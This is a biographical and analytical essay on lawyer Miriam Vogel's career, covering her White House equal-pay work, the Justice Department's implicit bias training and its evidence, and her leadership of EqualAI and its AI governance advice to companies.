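# Miriam Vogel's career: from the Justice Department to EqualAI and the chair of the National AI Advisory Committee

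## Legal training, early practice and equal-pay work at the White House

Miriam Vogel is an American lawyer who works on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). She heads EqualAI, a US nonprofit that began in 2018 to reduce gender bias in AI and now works on company AI governance and AI literacy. In 2022 she became the first chair of the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which Congress created to advise the president and the White House on AI. The committee has no regulatory power. She previously served in the Obama administration, first at the White House and then at the Justice Department as an Associate Deputy Attorney General, a senior aide in the office of the department's second-ranking official.

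| When | Post |
|---|---|
| No public dates | Student at the University of Michigan, then at Georgetown University Law Center |
| No public dates | Federal clerk in Denver |
| No public dates | Lawyer at Sheppard Mullin, Los Angeles |
| No public dates | Associate General Counsel, Dana-Farber Cancer Institute |
| Before 2001, on thin evidence | A post in the Clinton White House, title unknown |
| 2011 | Senior policy adviser in the Obama White House |
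| Probably 2011–12 | Acting Director of Justice and Regulatory Affairs; leader of the National Equal Pay Task Force |
| Mid-2010s | Associate Deputy Attorney General |
| December 2018 | First executive director of EqualAI, later its president and chief executive |
| 2022 | First chair of NAIAC, a post she has since left |

Most accounts of Vogel's career repeat a single biography, which she or her employer evidently supplied. Brookings, the Washington think tank, has the fullest version. AHIP's *Miriam Vogel*, from the trade association of US health insurers, and the version at MSI, a marketing research institute, use nearly the same sentences. Ten such pages therefore provide about as much evidence as one. Staff lists and agency statements are better evidence, but for Vogel they begin only in 2011.

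### Education and private practice

Vogel is a third-generation alumna of the University of Michigan. She earned her law degree at Georgetown and began her legal career as a federal clerk in Denver. Clerks usually spend a year or two researching the law and helping a judge draft opinions. Brookings does not identify the judge or the court, and Denver has both a federal trial court and a federal court of appeals.

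She then practised entertainment and corporate transactional law, which involves negotiating and drafting deals, at Sheppard Mullin in Los Angeles. Judging by the order of entries in the biography, she next worked as an in-house lawyer, with the title Associate General Counsel, at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, a hospital and research centre in Boston. Both jobs came before the Obama administration, but their exact dates are unknown. The short descriptions of them give no sign that either involved pay discrimination or technology policy.

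Vogel also worked as general counsel of WestExec Advisors, a Washington advisory firm. Global Data Innovation's *Miriam Vogel* lists this job directly before Dana-Farber, but the two belong to different periods of her life. She was working at WestExec in December 2018, according to *Former White House Official and Associate Deputy Attorney General Miriam Vogel* (2018), a press release from LivePerson, the software company behind EqualAI, announcing her appointment to EqualAI.

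Biographies from Brookings and LivePerson say Vogel has worked in all three branches of the federal government. Her clerkship was in the judicial branch, and her White House and Justice Department posts were in the executive branch. Neither biography identifies her job in the legislative branch.

### Which two White Houses

According to the same biographies, Vogel served in two White Houses, but accounts differ on which two. *Miriam Vogel delivered implicit bias training for Obama* (Donaldson, 2019), a profile in the Australian outlet The Mandarin, lists the Obama and Clinton administrations. At least one other biography lists the Obama and Biden administrations.

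The Biden version cannot be right, because LivePerson was already crediting her with "two tours at the White House" in December 2018, more than two years before Biden took office. During his presidency she advised the White House from outside as NAIAC chair, which may have caused the confusion.

That leaves Clinton, but the evidence is weak. Donaldson gave no title or dates, Brookings mentions two administrations but names only Obama's, and no official record of a Clinton-era post has been found. Clinton left office in January 2001, so Vogel would have held the job early in her working life, perhaps before law school. She certainly worked in the Obama White House and probably held a junior post in the Clinton one.

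### Acting Director of Justice and Regulatory Affairs

Vogel's Obama years are better documented. The White House must send Congress a list of its staff with their titles and salaries every year, and the Los Angeles Times has republished several of these lists. Its *White House salaries, 2011* lists "Vogel, Miriam H." as a senior policy adviser. That entry is the firmest date in her early career, though it doesn't establish when she arrived.

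Her biographies list a different title, Acting Director of Justice and Regulatory Affairs. On the 2011 list, the closest post was special assistant to the president for justice and regulatory policy, held by Steven Croley. In the Los Angeles Times' *White House salaries, 2012*, Croley was a senior counsel to the president, Tonya Robinson had the justice and regulatory post, and Miriam Vogel no longer appeared. Since an acting director runs an office while it has no permanent head, Vogel probably ran this one between Croley and Robinson, at some point in 2011 or 2012. This is an inference, because neither list names an acting director, but a yearly list could easily miss an appointment that lasted a few months.

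Vogel most likely does not appear on the 2012 list of White House staff because she had left by then, though an official on loan from another agency might also have dropped off the list. Her absence is unlikely to be due to which offices the lists cover. The list covers both the White House Office and the Domestic Policy Council, which coordinates the president's domestic agenda, according to a White House statement that the legal-news blog beSpacific reprinted in *2011 Annual Report to Congress on White House Staff*.

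Brookings describes a broad advisory portfolio that included women's and LGBT policy, regulation, food safety and criminal justice. The National Equal Pay Task Force is the only task that every version of her biography singles out.

### The National Equal Pay Task Force

President Obama set up the task force in January 2010, after a pledge to "crack down on violations of equal pay laws". Those laws were the Equal Pay Act of 1963 and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars sex discrimination in employment generally. Women in full-time work still earned about 77 cents for every dollar that men earned. Some of this raw gap reflected differences in occupation and experience, and an enforcement body could address only the part due to discrimination. *Understand the Basics*, a White House web guide, stated that a gap remained after adjusting for such differences and that discrimination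 helped to explain it.

Four agencies sat on the task force, each with a different piece of the job:

- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) takes complaints from workers, which it calls charges, investigates them, and can sue private employers.
- The Justice Department can sue state and local governments as employers.
- The Labor Department took part through two offices, as the Women's Bureau (2013) noted: the bureau itself, which does research and outreach, and the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, which checks companies that hold government contracts.
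- The Office of Personnel Management oversees the federal government's own civilian workforce.

So a worker with a pay complaint might fall under one agency, two or none, depending on the employer. The Paycheck Fairness Act, which would have strengthened workers' remedies, had stalled in the Senate. A law-firm analysis on JD Supra described the task force as the administration's way of using the agencies' combined existing powers in the meantime.

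The task force's coordination consisted of recommendations, training and publicity. Its first recommendations came out in July 2010 through two other White House bodies, the Vice President's Middle Class Task Force and the Council on Women and Girls, according to MomsRising's *Mom Advocate Praises Recommendations to Strengthen and Enforce Equal Pay Laws* (2010). The advocacy group urged agencies and Congress to act on them quickly. The EEOC then trained more than 2,000 federal, state and local employees to identify, investigate and remedy pay discrimination, according to a statement by its then chair, Jacqueline Berrien, in beSpacific's *50th Anniversary of the Equal Pay Act* (2013).

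In early 2012 the Labor Department and the task force ran the Equal Pay App Challenge, a competition for software developers. Entrants used public data to build tools that would show typical salaries, help with pay negotiations or offer career coaching. The White House's *FACT SHEET* on the results justified the competition on the grounds that pay gaps persist partly because people cannot find out what a job normally pays. The department announced the winners on Equal Pay Day, 17 April 2012, and that day also published two brochures on employees' rights and employers' duties.

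Vogel's name appears once in the official material, as the byline of a post dated 15 March 2012 on the White House's *Council on Women and Girls Blog*. The post invited readers to meet the task force's members and send them questions. The White House's *Read all posts tagged Equal Pay* lists it as "Ask Your Question: National Equal Pay Task Force", with a summary that mistakenly dates the group's work from 2012 instead of 2010. Neither index gives Vogel's job title. When the task force published its accomplishments report a month later, the White House's *Securing Equal Pay* (2012) commended the professionals from the member agencies but named no coordinator.

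The evidence that she led the task force therefore comes from the biographies. The byline fits well with this, since a White House coordinator would be likely to introduce an interagency group to the public. The dates are less clear. According to LivePerson, she led the group as acting director. If so, she took it over when it had existed for at least a year, and probably led it for a year or less.

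### What the agencies recovered

The task force published reports in April 2012 and June 2013. Two sums of money have been linked to its work, and the smaller is reasonably well supported. The EEOC obtained over $78 million for victims of gender-based wage discrimination between January 2010 and March 2013, according to an EEOC press release relayed by Women on Business, a business website. Over the same period it received nearly 20,000 charges of wage discrimination, 9,000 of which concerned gender.

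The $78 million figure comes from a business website, a weak source for a government statistic, but it fits the EEOC's own figure for 2012. It averages $24 million a year over 39 months, and the EEOC reported just over $24 million for the 2012 fiscal year, counting both administrative enforcement (settling a charge without going to court) and lawsuits. In *Equal Pay Day*, a message from Berrien's successor as EEOC chair, Yang (2015) counted only administrative enforcement and put the relief since 2010 at over $85 million. That is only $7 million more after two further years, but the $78 million very likely includes lawsuits. The charge counts are harder to reconcile. The EEOC reported more than 4,100 gender-based wage charges in fiscal 2012, whereas 9,000 over the whole period averages fewer than 2,800 a year. Either 2012 was exceptional or the two counts were based on different definitions.

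The larger sum, over $381 million, is supposedly what the EEOC obtained for victims of sex discrimination between January 2010 and March 2012. It remains unconfirmed because neither of the White House's announcements of the 2012 report includes a dollar total, and the EEOC statements above do not include the figure. Even if the figure is correct, it would be a mistake to quote it as money recovered for unequal pay, because sex discrimination also covers harassment, pregnancy discrimination and refusals to hire or promote.

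The Labor Department's contract-compliance office worked on a far smaller scale. In about four years from January 2010, it resolved over 90 pay cases and recovered some $3.3 million for more than 1,400 workers, or roughly $2,400 each, according to the National Law Review's *Making Progress Equal Pay Enforcement Program 4 Years Later*. A 2011 settlement brought $250,000 to 124 women in pharmaceutical sales at AstraZeneca, who had earned an average of $1,700 less than their male colleagues. Another settlement concerned Hispanic production workers at the device maker Medtronic, so not all of the $3.3 million was for pay gaps between women and men.

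Very little of the money can be credited to Vogel, at least directly. Investigators and lawyers at the agencies built the cases, and the EEOC is an independent commission that does not take its cases from White House staff. The $78 million also covers a period that starts before her likely stint as acting director and runs to March 2013, well after her name had gone from the staff list. The White House wrote in 2012 that enforcement actions had increased, but without the earlier figures there is no way to tell by how much, and a single large case can obscure a trend. The EEOC's settlement with the bank Morgan Stanley, which Berrien cited among the agency's achievements since 1965, was worth $54 million, equivalent to more than two-thirds of the 39-month total.

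A coordinator can more plausibly take credit for changes in what agencies choose to work on. The most suggestive evidence comes from the contract-compliance office, which had handled only a handful of pay discrimination cases a year before they came to feature in about a third of its successful settlements. White House task forces exist to bring about this kind of shift, but the office's own leadership also wanted it, and no public document connects the change to anything Vogel did.

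## Building anti-bias training for federal agents and prosecutors

By January 2016 Vogel was an Associate Deputy Attorney General under Deputy Attorney General Sally Yates. According to Brookings, she advised Yates and the Attorney General on legal, policy and operational questions and helped manage the multibillion-dollar budgets of the department's divisions. She also represented the department in briefings for staff from the White House, Congress and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. There is more public record of her work on the department's campaign against intellectual property theft and its training on implicit bias.

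### Intellectual property

Vogel's intellectual property work is the best documented part of the job, because she signed an article about it. The article, a guide to the department's Task Force on Intellectual Property, appeared directly after an introduction by Yates in *Prosecuting Intellectual Property Crimes* (2016), an issue of the United States Attorneys' Bulletin, a journal for federal prosecutors. According to the author's note, Vogel was the task force's "staff lead" and had concentrated on intellectual property law in private practice and as an in-house lawyer.

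Attorney General Eric Holder had created the task force in 2010, with the Deputy Attorney General as chair and the heads of the department's main divisions as members. Like the equal-pay task force Vogel had led at the White House, it coordinated bodies that kept their own powers. The FBI and the prosecutors still brought the cases, but the task force steered them towards counterfeit goods that endanger health or safety, theft of trade secrets, and large-scale counterfeiting and piracy.

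The *PRO IP Act Annual Report FY 2016* records that the Department of Justice gave seven state and local agencies grants worth $2.2 million that year. In the twelve months to June 2016, agencies with such grants arrested 342 people and "disrupted or dismantled" 353 piracy or counterfeiting organisations, so disrupting an organisation evidently did not always involve an arrest. Local police made these arrests, and the grant programme was older than the task force, though the department attributed its intellectual property work in general to the task force's direction and support. "Staff lead" describes Vogel's role more exactly than Brookings's statement that she "spearheaded" the department's efforts, since Yates chaired the task force.

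### Why the department wanted the training

The implicit bias training was a much larger project, on a subject Vogel later took up in AI. An implicit bias is an unconscious association between a group of people and a stereotype. In *Implicit Bias Training*, a memo to all the department's agents and prosecutors, Yates (2016) distinguished it from explicit bias, or open prejudice. She argued that implicit bias could change where investigators look for evidence, and how they analyse it, without their noticing.

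The Department of Justice's *FAQs on Implicit Bias* describe the psychology behind the training. People automatically sort strangers into groups and apply the group's stereotype to each stranger. They can do this without hostility, just by knowing the stereotype, so an agent who sincerely rejects a stereotype might still act on it. The department believed that people could reduce such biases by acknowledging them, having positive contact with the group and learning facts that contradict the stereotype. It also believed that people with enough information and motivation could override an automatic reaction with a deliberate one.

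The department had already promoted such training to state and local police for years. Its community policing office had worked on a programme with the University of South Florida since 2008, and had helped to train more than 2,600 state and local officers since 2010. After the police shooting of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014, a presidential task force also recommended such training. The department's own staff had received only occasional sessions, and it had been criticised for this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why the Department of Justice wants to force its 28,000 employees*. In her memo, Yates presented the new programme as a way to improve investigations and relations with the public, and did not mention the criticism.

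Vogel was too confident about the science. She wrote that research suggested "the vast majority of people" could counter the effects of their biases with awareness and training. That same week, scholars told the Los Angeles Times that research on the training's effectiveness was limited at best.

### How the programme worked

The Department of Justice announced the programme on 27 June 2016. It was to train more than 23,000 agents at the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, and the US Marshals Service. It would also cover about 5,800 attorneys in the 94 US Attorney's Offices, which prosecute most federal crimes. The inspector general's agents and the prosecutors at the department's other divisions would follow.

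For the agents, the department adapted Fair and Impartial Policing, a course by Lorie Fridell, a criminologist at the University of South Florida. *Curriculum Vita* (Fridell, 2023) lists a $302,000 project for the federal version, funded by the Attorney General's office and dated 2015 to 2017, so work on it probably began at least six months before the announcement.

Fridell's team wrote three versions of the training: one for executives, one for supervisors, and one for line agents and academy recruits. Each covered the research and how bias could affect policing decisions, and included exercises for participants to explore their own possible biases. The line version focused on daily operations, including encounters with the public. The supervisors' version covered the same material, plus hiring and promotion.

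Instructors were supposed to avoid blaming trainees. Fridell had found that many local officers arrived defensive or even hostile because they took the course as an accusation of prejudice, as she explained in *DOJ adopts professor's police training program*, an article in her university's student newspaper, The Oracle.

Prosecutors had a separate curriculum, whose author the department did not name. The department hired outside consultants, according to the ABA Journal's *ABA leaders praise Department of Justice for introducing implicit bias training*, and David Harris, a law professor at the University of Pittsburgh, helped develop the programme in a background role.

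The department trained its leaders first. On 28 June, Yates and the heads of the four agencies took a two-and-a-half-hour class. Early sessions of the executive and supervisor versions followed over the next few days, but the line version, meant for by far the largest group, was still untested. Fridell expected to revise the material based on participants' comments. In October her team would begin teaching agency staff to run the course themselves, since a handful of outside experts could not teach 23,000 people in the "year or more" the department had allowed.

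That made the programme feasible, but its quality would depend on instructors who were new to the subject. The length of the training was another concern. Harris told the ABA Journal that an instructor could raise awareness in about an hour, but teaching people how bias affects their own decisions could take days.

### Vogel's part in it

None of the department's launch documents name Vogel. Yates signed the memo, the press release quoted her and Attorney General Loretta Lynch, and the FAQ credited Fridell and her team with the curricula for agents. Vogel's author's note in the United States Attorneys' Bulletin, published when Fridell's project was probably under way, lists her work on the department's Community Relations Service, which mediates local conflicts, and on intellectual property and antitrust, but not on the training.

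The claim that Vogel "led the creation and development" of the programme, under Yates's direction, comes from her biographies, including the one at Brookings, but it is believable. The memo came out of the office where she worked, and government announcements rarely name staff at her level. Most likely Yates made the decision, Fridell wrote the agents' course, and Vogel managed the project. Getting four law enforcement agencies and 94 prosecutors' offices to adopt one programme would have been a substantial job, but it would not make her the author of the curriculum, and her biographies do not claim that she was.

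### Whether such training works

Attendance is the easiest measure of training to collect, but the least informative. A proper evaluation would measure whether people learned anything, used it at work, and then changed their decisions. Measuring changes in decisions would also require a comparison with similar people who had not yet taken the course, because arrests and searches rise and fall for many other reasons. No such evaluation of the federal programme is publicly known.

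The nearest substitute is a trial of Fridell's original curriculum in the New York City Police Department. In *Implicit Bias Training for Police*, Worden, Najdowski and colleagues (2024) studied 14,471 officers who each received one day of training between May 2018 and April 2019. Every police command eventually took the course, but in a random order, so the researchers could compare commands that had finished with those still waiting (a stepped-wedge design).

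The team then examined police records of stops, frisks, searches, arrests, summonses and uses of force. For each type of action, they estimated how likely the person subjected to it was to be Black or Hispanic rather than White, and whether the training changed that likelihood. None of the estimated effects was statistically significant, so chance could plausibly account for all of them.

*The Impacts of Implicit Bias Awareness Training in the NYPD* (Worden, McLean and colleagues, 2020), an earlier report on the same trial, also includes a survey of officers. The results weaken at each step from the training to officers' work on the street.

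| Question | Result in New York |
|---|---|
| Did officers know more about implicit bias? | Moderate gain, part of which later faded |
| Did their attitudes to discrimination change? | Fairly small effect, though most already saw it as a problem |
| Had they tried to use the training in the past month? | 42% no, 31% sometimes, 27% frequently |
| Did racial disparities in enforcement shrink? | No detectable change |

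Fridell disputed that her course had failed. "We believe that our training reduces biased behavior", she said in South Carolina Public Radio's *NYPD Study*, an NPR report from September 2020, adding that changes could have occurred undetected. She also said New York had already been trying to reduce the role of race in police stops, which may have made the data less clear.

Fridell's argument is logically sound, and Worden himself called the finding a "null result" that neither proves nor disproves an effect on behaviour. A small improvement among the minority of officers who often used the training could easily disappear in the average. But this means only that the course might work, and Fridell, who had an obvious interest in the answer, offered no measurements of her own to show that it does.

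Benjamin Tucker, first deputy commissioner of the New York police, told NPR that his department's training was never meant to change enforcement, and that awareness was worth the $5.5 million spent on training 36,000 officers. That is about $150 an officer. The Justice Department could not easily have used the same defence, because Yates had justified its programme on the grounds that bias affected investigations.

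A more basic problem is that the training may have targeted the wrong cause. In their 2020 report, Worden and colleagues accepted that police officers, like other people, hold unconscious biases, but found no scientific evidence directly linking those biases to disparities in enforcement. If the disparities have other causes, even an excellent course would not reduce them.

This gives some support to an early objection to the Justice Department's programme. Von Spakovsky (2016) attacked the programme soon after its launch, in *Implicit Bias at the Washington Post*. He was a legal fellow at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and had worked in the department's Civil Rights Division. His main target was the Implicit Association Test, which infers unconscious bias from how quickly people pair groups with positive or negative words. He cited a 2012 legal analysis that called findings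 on unconscious racism "contested research", and complained that supporters of the training left out its limitations.

Von Spakovsky had good grounds for that claim. Joshua Correll, a psychologist who studies racial bias, told NPR in 2020 that the literature did not support the expectation that trainers could reduce people's implicit bias. Von Spakovsky also argued in his article that the bias he had seen in the Civil Rights Division was against White people, and that crime rates explained the racial pattern of police killings, but neither point bears on whether a course can change how an agent makes decisions.

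Destiny Peery, a law professor at Northwestern University, told the Los Angeles Times she worried that the fashionable focus on implicit bias was crowding out discussion of institutional bias and of training officers to calm violent situations.

The New York result is hard to apply to federal agents. A patrol officer makes many quick decisions about strangers, often with very little information, and unconscious stereotypes have the most influence under those conditions. Federal work is much less spontaneous, as Fridell acknowledged when she began adapting the course. Agents might have less bias of this kind to correct, or they might have more time to apply what they had learned. The effect would also be harder to measure, since an investigation that lasts for months doesn't produce data comparable to a database of street stops. The trial did not cover prosecutors. It remains the best evidence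 available, and it gives little reason to expect that the federal version changed who was investigated or charged.

### What became of the programme

The Obama administration left office less than seven months after the launch, and no public count of the people trained by then has been found. Lynch (2017) reported in *Record of Progress and Vision for the Future* that the department now required all its employees to take the training. The Department of Justice's *Priorities of Former Deputy Attorney General Sally Q. Yates* recorded that it had "launched" the programme for 23,000 agents and 6,500 prosecutors, which are the numbers of people who were supposed to attend. The sessions for agency instructors were not due to begin until October, so most line agents had probably not taken the course when the administration changed.

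In September 2020 President Trump issued an executive order against racial bias training that he considered divisive. On 8 October Lee Lofthus, the Justice Department's head of administration, suspended all diversity and inclusion training, programmes and events during paid working time (Kopan, 2020, *Justice Dept. cancels diversity training, including for immigration judges*). Any new diversity training would need approval from the federal Office of Personnel Management. The suspension was worded broadly enough to cover the implicit bias course, if it was still running.

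President Biden rescinded Trump's order on 20 January 2021, his first day in office, according to *Reported*, an entry by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. That removed the reason for suspending the 2016 course, but it is unclear whether the department then resumed it, replaced it or let it lapse.

A more specific reversal came on 5 February 2025, when Attorney General Pam Bondi ordered every part of the department, in a memo, to end its diversity, equity and inclusion programmes and report back by 15 March (Department of Justice, 2025). She told them to pay particular attention to references in training to "unconscious bias", the term the department had used to define implicit bias in 2016. Any part of the course that remained could not have continued under that instruction without dropping its subject.

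## Leading EqualAI and teaching technology law

After leaving the Justice Department, Vogel became general counsel of WestExec Advisors and taught part-time at Georgetown's law school. She held both positions in December 2018, when LivePerson announced her appointment as EqualAI's first executive director. By August 2020 she was EqualAI's president and chief executive.

LivePerson gave the name of Vogel's course as Technology Law and Policy in the Digital Age. No public syllabus or course listing has turned up, so the name is the only guide to its content. It is also unclear when she taught it. In January 2025, EqualAI (2025) wrote that she "has also taught" the subject, so she had probably stopped by then. The Responsible AI Institute listed her as an adjunct professor when she joined its board, but the same line included her old government jobs, so she may not have been teaching at the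 time.

### Origins, money and independence

LivePerson sells software for automated conversations with customers. Its founder and chief executive, Robert LoCascio, launched EqualAI at the Cannes advertising festival on 19 June 2018, according to LivePerson's *Business Leaders Call For New Ethical Standards Within AI* (2018). Eleven people from business, technology and academia backed the launch. LivePerson later credited four of them as his co-founders: Arianna Huffington, the Wikipedia founder Jimmy Wales, the computer scientist Justine Cassell and the British entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox. According to the launch announcement, a report of practical steps for businesses was due that September. In December LivePerson still described a framework as future work for EqualAI, so Vogel probably took over a campaign with few finished products.

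LivePerson kept close ties to EqualAI for years. LoCascio and Monica Greenberg, the company's general counsel, sat on EqualAI's board until 24 October 2024. When EqualAI issued a public pledge in 2020, a LivePerson employee was the press contact.

EqualAI's main organisation is a 501(c)(6) nonprofit, a tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce rather than charities. It also controls a small charity whose mission is to teach the public about safe and effective uses of AI, according to Charity Navigator's *Equalai Charitable Foundation*.

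Most of EqualAI's money comes from companies. In 2024 the main organisation had revenue of $542,701, of which $500,000 was membership dues, according to a tax filing republished by Siviq, a nonprofit data site. It had five employees and spent $823,431, leaving a deficit of $280,730 and net assets of $380,829. Vogel received about $254,000 in pay and benefits, including about $10,000 from the linked charity. The equivalent filing for 2022, in Intellispect's *Equalai Initiative Corp*, lists her as working 0.75 hours a week with no pay. Running the organisation would probably take more time than that, so she may have had another source of pay for the work, but the filing does not identify one.

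An undated version of EqualAI's *Membership* page lists seven members: AWS, M&T Bank, PepsiCo, SAS Institute, Starbucks, Verizon and Priceline. Top-tier members could "lead in the establishment of the certification", so firms that build or use AI could pay to help write the standard for its responsible use.

EqualAI's closest response to concerns about its members' influence is the set of conflict-of-interest rules in its 2024 filing. Directors must disclose any financial interest in a transaction before the board and abstain from voting on it, and independent directors approve the president's pay. According to the filing, six of the seven voting directors are independent. But the rules don't cover the content of EqualAI's advice, and the treasurer, Reggie Townsend, works for SAS, a member. The departure of the two LivePerson directors ended one tie but did not change who funds EqualAI. Nothing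 public suggests that members dictate the advice, but EqualAI gets 92% of its revenue from dues, so it has little incentive to publish a member's failures.

### Bias in people and bias in models

Vogel said in 2018 that the job "blends the work that I have focused on throughout my career". She explained her reasoning most fully in a 2024 interview on the SAS podcast Pondering AI. She argued that bias in AI resembled the bias she had dealt with through the equal-pay task force and the Justice Department training, calling them "similar issues with similar solutions".

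Bias in AI can arise in much the same way as implicit bias in people. A hiring model trained on a company's past decisions can reproduce a preference that nobody programmed, much as people can absorb a stereotype they would reject if asked. Vogel gave the example of mortgage software that judges creditworthiness by proxies for race and class, repeating old patterns of housing discrimination. EqualAI's "operating thesis" is that bias can enter when people choose the problem, when they collect the data and when they decide what to test.

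Equal-pay enforcement is a better parallel for remedies than the training is. An investigator compares what men and women earn for the same work, and an employer can owe back pay even if its managers didn't intend to discriminate. A company can likewise check a model by its results.

Training a person is different because it has to make them aware of their bias and motivate them to do better, and the result is hard to measure. Even with police records to study, the researchers in New York could not tell whether the course had changed officers' behaviour. But a company can test a hiring model by giving it the same application under two different names and comparing the scores, and it can repeat this thousands of times. If it finds a problem, engineers can change the data, the inputs or the pass mark and measure again, or the company can stop using the model.

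A popular hiring tool can make the same mistake at every company that licenses it, while a biased manager affects only one department. A later update can also undo a fix, which is why Vogel told Pondering AI that test information "will go stale".

The weak evidence for implicit bias training is therefore no reason to doubt the testing of models, but it does count against another part of EqualAI's early advice. In an older framework on its website, EqualAI told companies to train employees to recognise implicit bias in hiring and promotion. That training relies on the same uncertain mechanism as the police course.

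### The procedure she recommends to companies

Vogel calls her basic advice "good AI hygiene". In an interview for LivePerson's *Managing AI chatbots to be less discriminatory* (2022), she divided responsible AI governance into five tasks:

1. Choose which values and biases to test for routinely.
2. Decide at which stages to test, from before the design to after deployment.
3. Set how often to test.
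4. Record the findings and the completion of each stage.
5. Name a person who is ultimately responsible, answers questions and passes problems upwards.

A company has to know where it uses AI before it can do any of this. Vogel told Pondering AI that companies often assure her they use no AI, but that every company she has sent to ask its human resources team has found some. EqualAI's *AI Governance Playbook for Boards* (2026) starts with an inventory. It cites a 2025 survey of company directors in which only 23% of boards had audited where their company was using AI.

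Suppose a company licenses a tool that screens job applications and decides to test whether it rejects women more often than men. The company adopts the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law that a difference deserves investigation if one group's pass rate is below 80% of another's. It will test the tool before launch, every quarter, and after each update from the vendor.

| Invented test results | Men passed | Women passed | Women's rate as a share of men's |
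|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch, 600 men and 400 women | 180 (30%) | 80 (20%) | 67% |
| Same applications, after a repair | 168 (28%) | 100 (25%) | 89% |
| Next quarter, 600 new men and 400 new women | 174 (29%) | 84 (21%) | 72% |

The first result fails the test. Staff discover that the tool marks applicants down for gaps in employment, which more of the women have. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids different cut-off scores by sex, so the company cannot lower the pass mark for women. It gets the vendor to remove the penalty, reruns the same applications and records the improvement. The head of recruitment, the named person, approves the launch.

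Three months later the tool fails again. The records show that the vendor updated it between the two tests, so the head of recruitment suspends it and asks the vendor what changed. The company might have missed the problem without a testing schedule, and it would have struggled to trace the cause if it hadn't kept records.

The procedure helps less with choosing the measure. If experienced recruiters judged 40% of the men qualified but only 30% of the women, a tool that matched their judgments perfectly would pass women at 75% of the men's rate and fail the four-fifths test. The company would then have to decide whether the tool was unfair, the recruiters were unfair, or the job requirements were wrong. Vogel's five tasks make someone responsible for that decision but don't include a method for making it.

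EqualAI expanded the advice in a 2023 white paper written with executives from its training programme. The paper recommended that one senior executive answer to a committee for AI governance, that companies involve non-technical staff, partly through bonuses, and that they seek feedback from outsiders. Axios' *Practical steps for companies to do AI right* (2023) noted that more than 40 organisations, frameworks and policy papers already addressed the same subject, and that the white paper might "simply add to the clutter". Vogel replied, in effect, that companies still needed practical help because the federal government's voluntary risk framework gave them only part of the guidance they needed.

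### Existing law and the vanished guidance

Vogel has long argued that existing law applies to AI. In Axios' *Companies carry more liability for AI than they realize* (2024), she said many companies wrongly believed that they had no liability for using generative AI, or that only the firms that built the technology were liable. *Is Your Use of AI Violating the Law?* (Vogel, Chertoff and colleagues, 2024), the 100-page law journal article that prompted the Axios story, surveyed the laws that companies should consider when they develop, license or use AI. Vogel wrote it with Michael Chertoff, a former Homeland Security secretary, and two others who had worked at EqualAI.

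The core of the argument is sound for hiring. Title VII covers an employer's decision whether a manager or a program makes it, and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) applies to an automated test that a disabled applicant cannot use. In her Pondering AI interview, Vogel cited several warnings from federal agencies to show that companies should take this seriously. The main ones came from the EEOC, alone or with other agencies, and they have fared badly since 2025.

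- **Hiring tools and civil rights law.** The EEOC's May 2023 document on AI and Title VII advised employers to check whether their tools disadvantaged a protected group. The agency removed it after Andrea Lucas became acting chair in 2025, as the law firm Cooley reported in Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025).
- **Disability.** The EEOC also removed its May 2022 document on AI and the ADA, which had accompanied a joint warning with the Justice Department.
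- **The joint statement with other agencies.** Vogel cited a statement by the EEOC, the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The EEOC page that held its joint statements was gone when the National Law Review checked on 21 March 2026. The last archived copy with full content dates from December 2024. The other agencies may have kept their own copies, and deleting a page does not formally withdraw a statement.

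The changes to the web pages did not change the law. Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, told TechTarget that the EEOC's guidance had only tried to help employers understand how existing Title VII doctrine would apply. *AI and Workplace Discrimination*, by the law firm Husch Blackwell, notes that workers can still sue over an employer's use of AI, and that some have.

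The EEOC has cut the jobs of many of its statisticians and labour economists, according to *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), an annual review by the law firm Seyfarth. Those specialists are critical to proving unintentional discrimination, the kind a hiring tool is most likely to cause. In September 2025 the agency also told its field offices to close complaints that rested only on unintentional discrimination. Vogel's warning about liability still holds, but her 2024 warning that federal agencies were "on the lookout" is now out of date for many of these cases.

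Vogel went too far when she told Pondering AI that "the user is the one who will be found liable", meaning the company that uses a tool and not its maker. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant's discrimination suit to proceed against Workday, which makes hiring software, on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers. Vogel made a safer claim to Axios that September, saying that liability does not rest solely with the builders.

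Her legal argument has since moved away from the agencies. She told Tech Brew (2025) to expect plenty of court cases to shape how the law applies to AI. The 2026 playbook relies on state laws and on directors' duty to make a good-faith effort to oversee legal risks.

### The pledge, the badge, the podcast and the book

EqualAI's first big public campaign under Vogel was the Pledge to Reduce Bias in AI, which EqualAI (2020) presented as a way for companies to act on their statements of support for Black Lives Matter. Signatories promised to test their AI regularly for unconscious bias, to take "appropriate, lawful action" on harmful patterns, and to ask vendors and partners to sign too. The first signatories included LivePerson, the health insurer Humana, the delivery company Postmates, the consultancy Cognizant, and the hiring software company Pymetrics. Vogel's former employer Sheppard Mullin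 later became the first law firm to sign, according to WestExec.

The text of the pledge has no deadlines, reporting duties or outside checks. Vogel said a pledge "will not solve all of our challenges". The list of signatories doesn't show which companies tested anything.

The badge programme is more demanding, with six monthly sessions on governance for senior executives. It began in September 2021 in collaboration with the World Economic Forum and had reached its fifth cohort by 2024. Speakers have included Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms and wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, and heads of responsible AI at Google and Microsoft. The programme brought in only $15,000 in 2024, but this is a poor measure of attendance because members receive reserved places. The badge, which EqualAI awards to executives for learning good practice, does not certify their companies' systems.

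Participants have praised the programme. EqualAI's web page for it quoted a Verizon vice-president who said the sessions had shaped how her team set priorities. Townsend of SAS, who has also served on EqualAI's board, endorsed it too. Testimonials chosen by the organiser are weak evidence, and there is no public data on how many graduates changed their company's testing or whether their systems became less biased.

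Vogel's podcast, *In AI We Trust?*, is meant for a wider audience. She first hosted it with Kay Firth-Butterfield of the World Economic Forum, and in 2022 she hoped to double the number of people learning from it. No audience figures are public. Her book *Governing the Machine* (2025), written with Ray Eitel-Porter and Paul Dongha, is a general guide for companies that want to use AI legally and ethically. The book is too recent for there to be much evidence of its influence.

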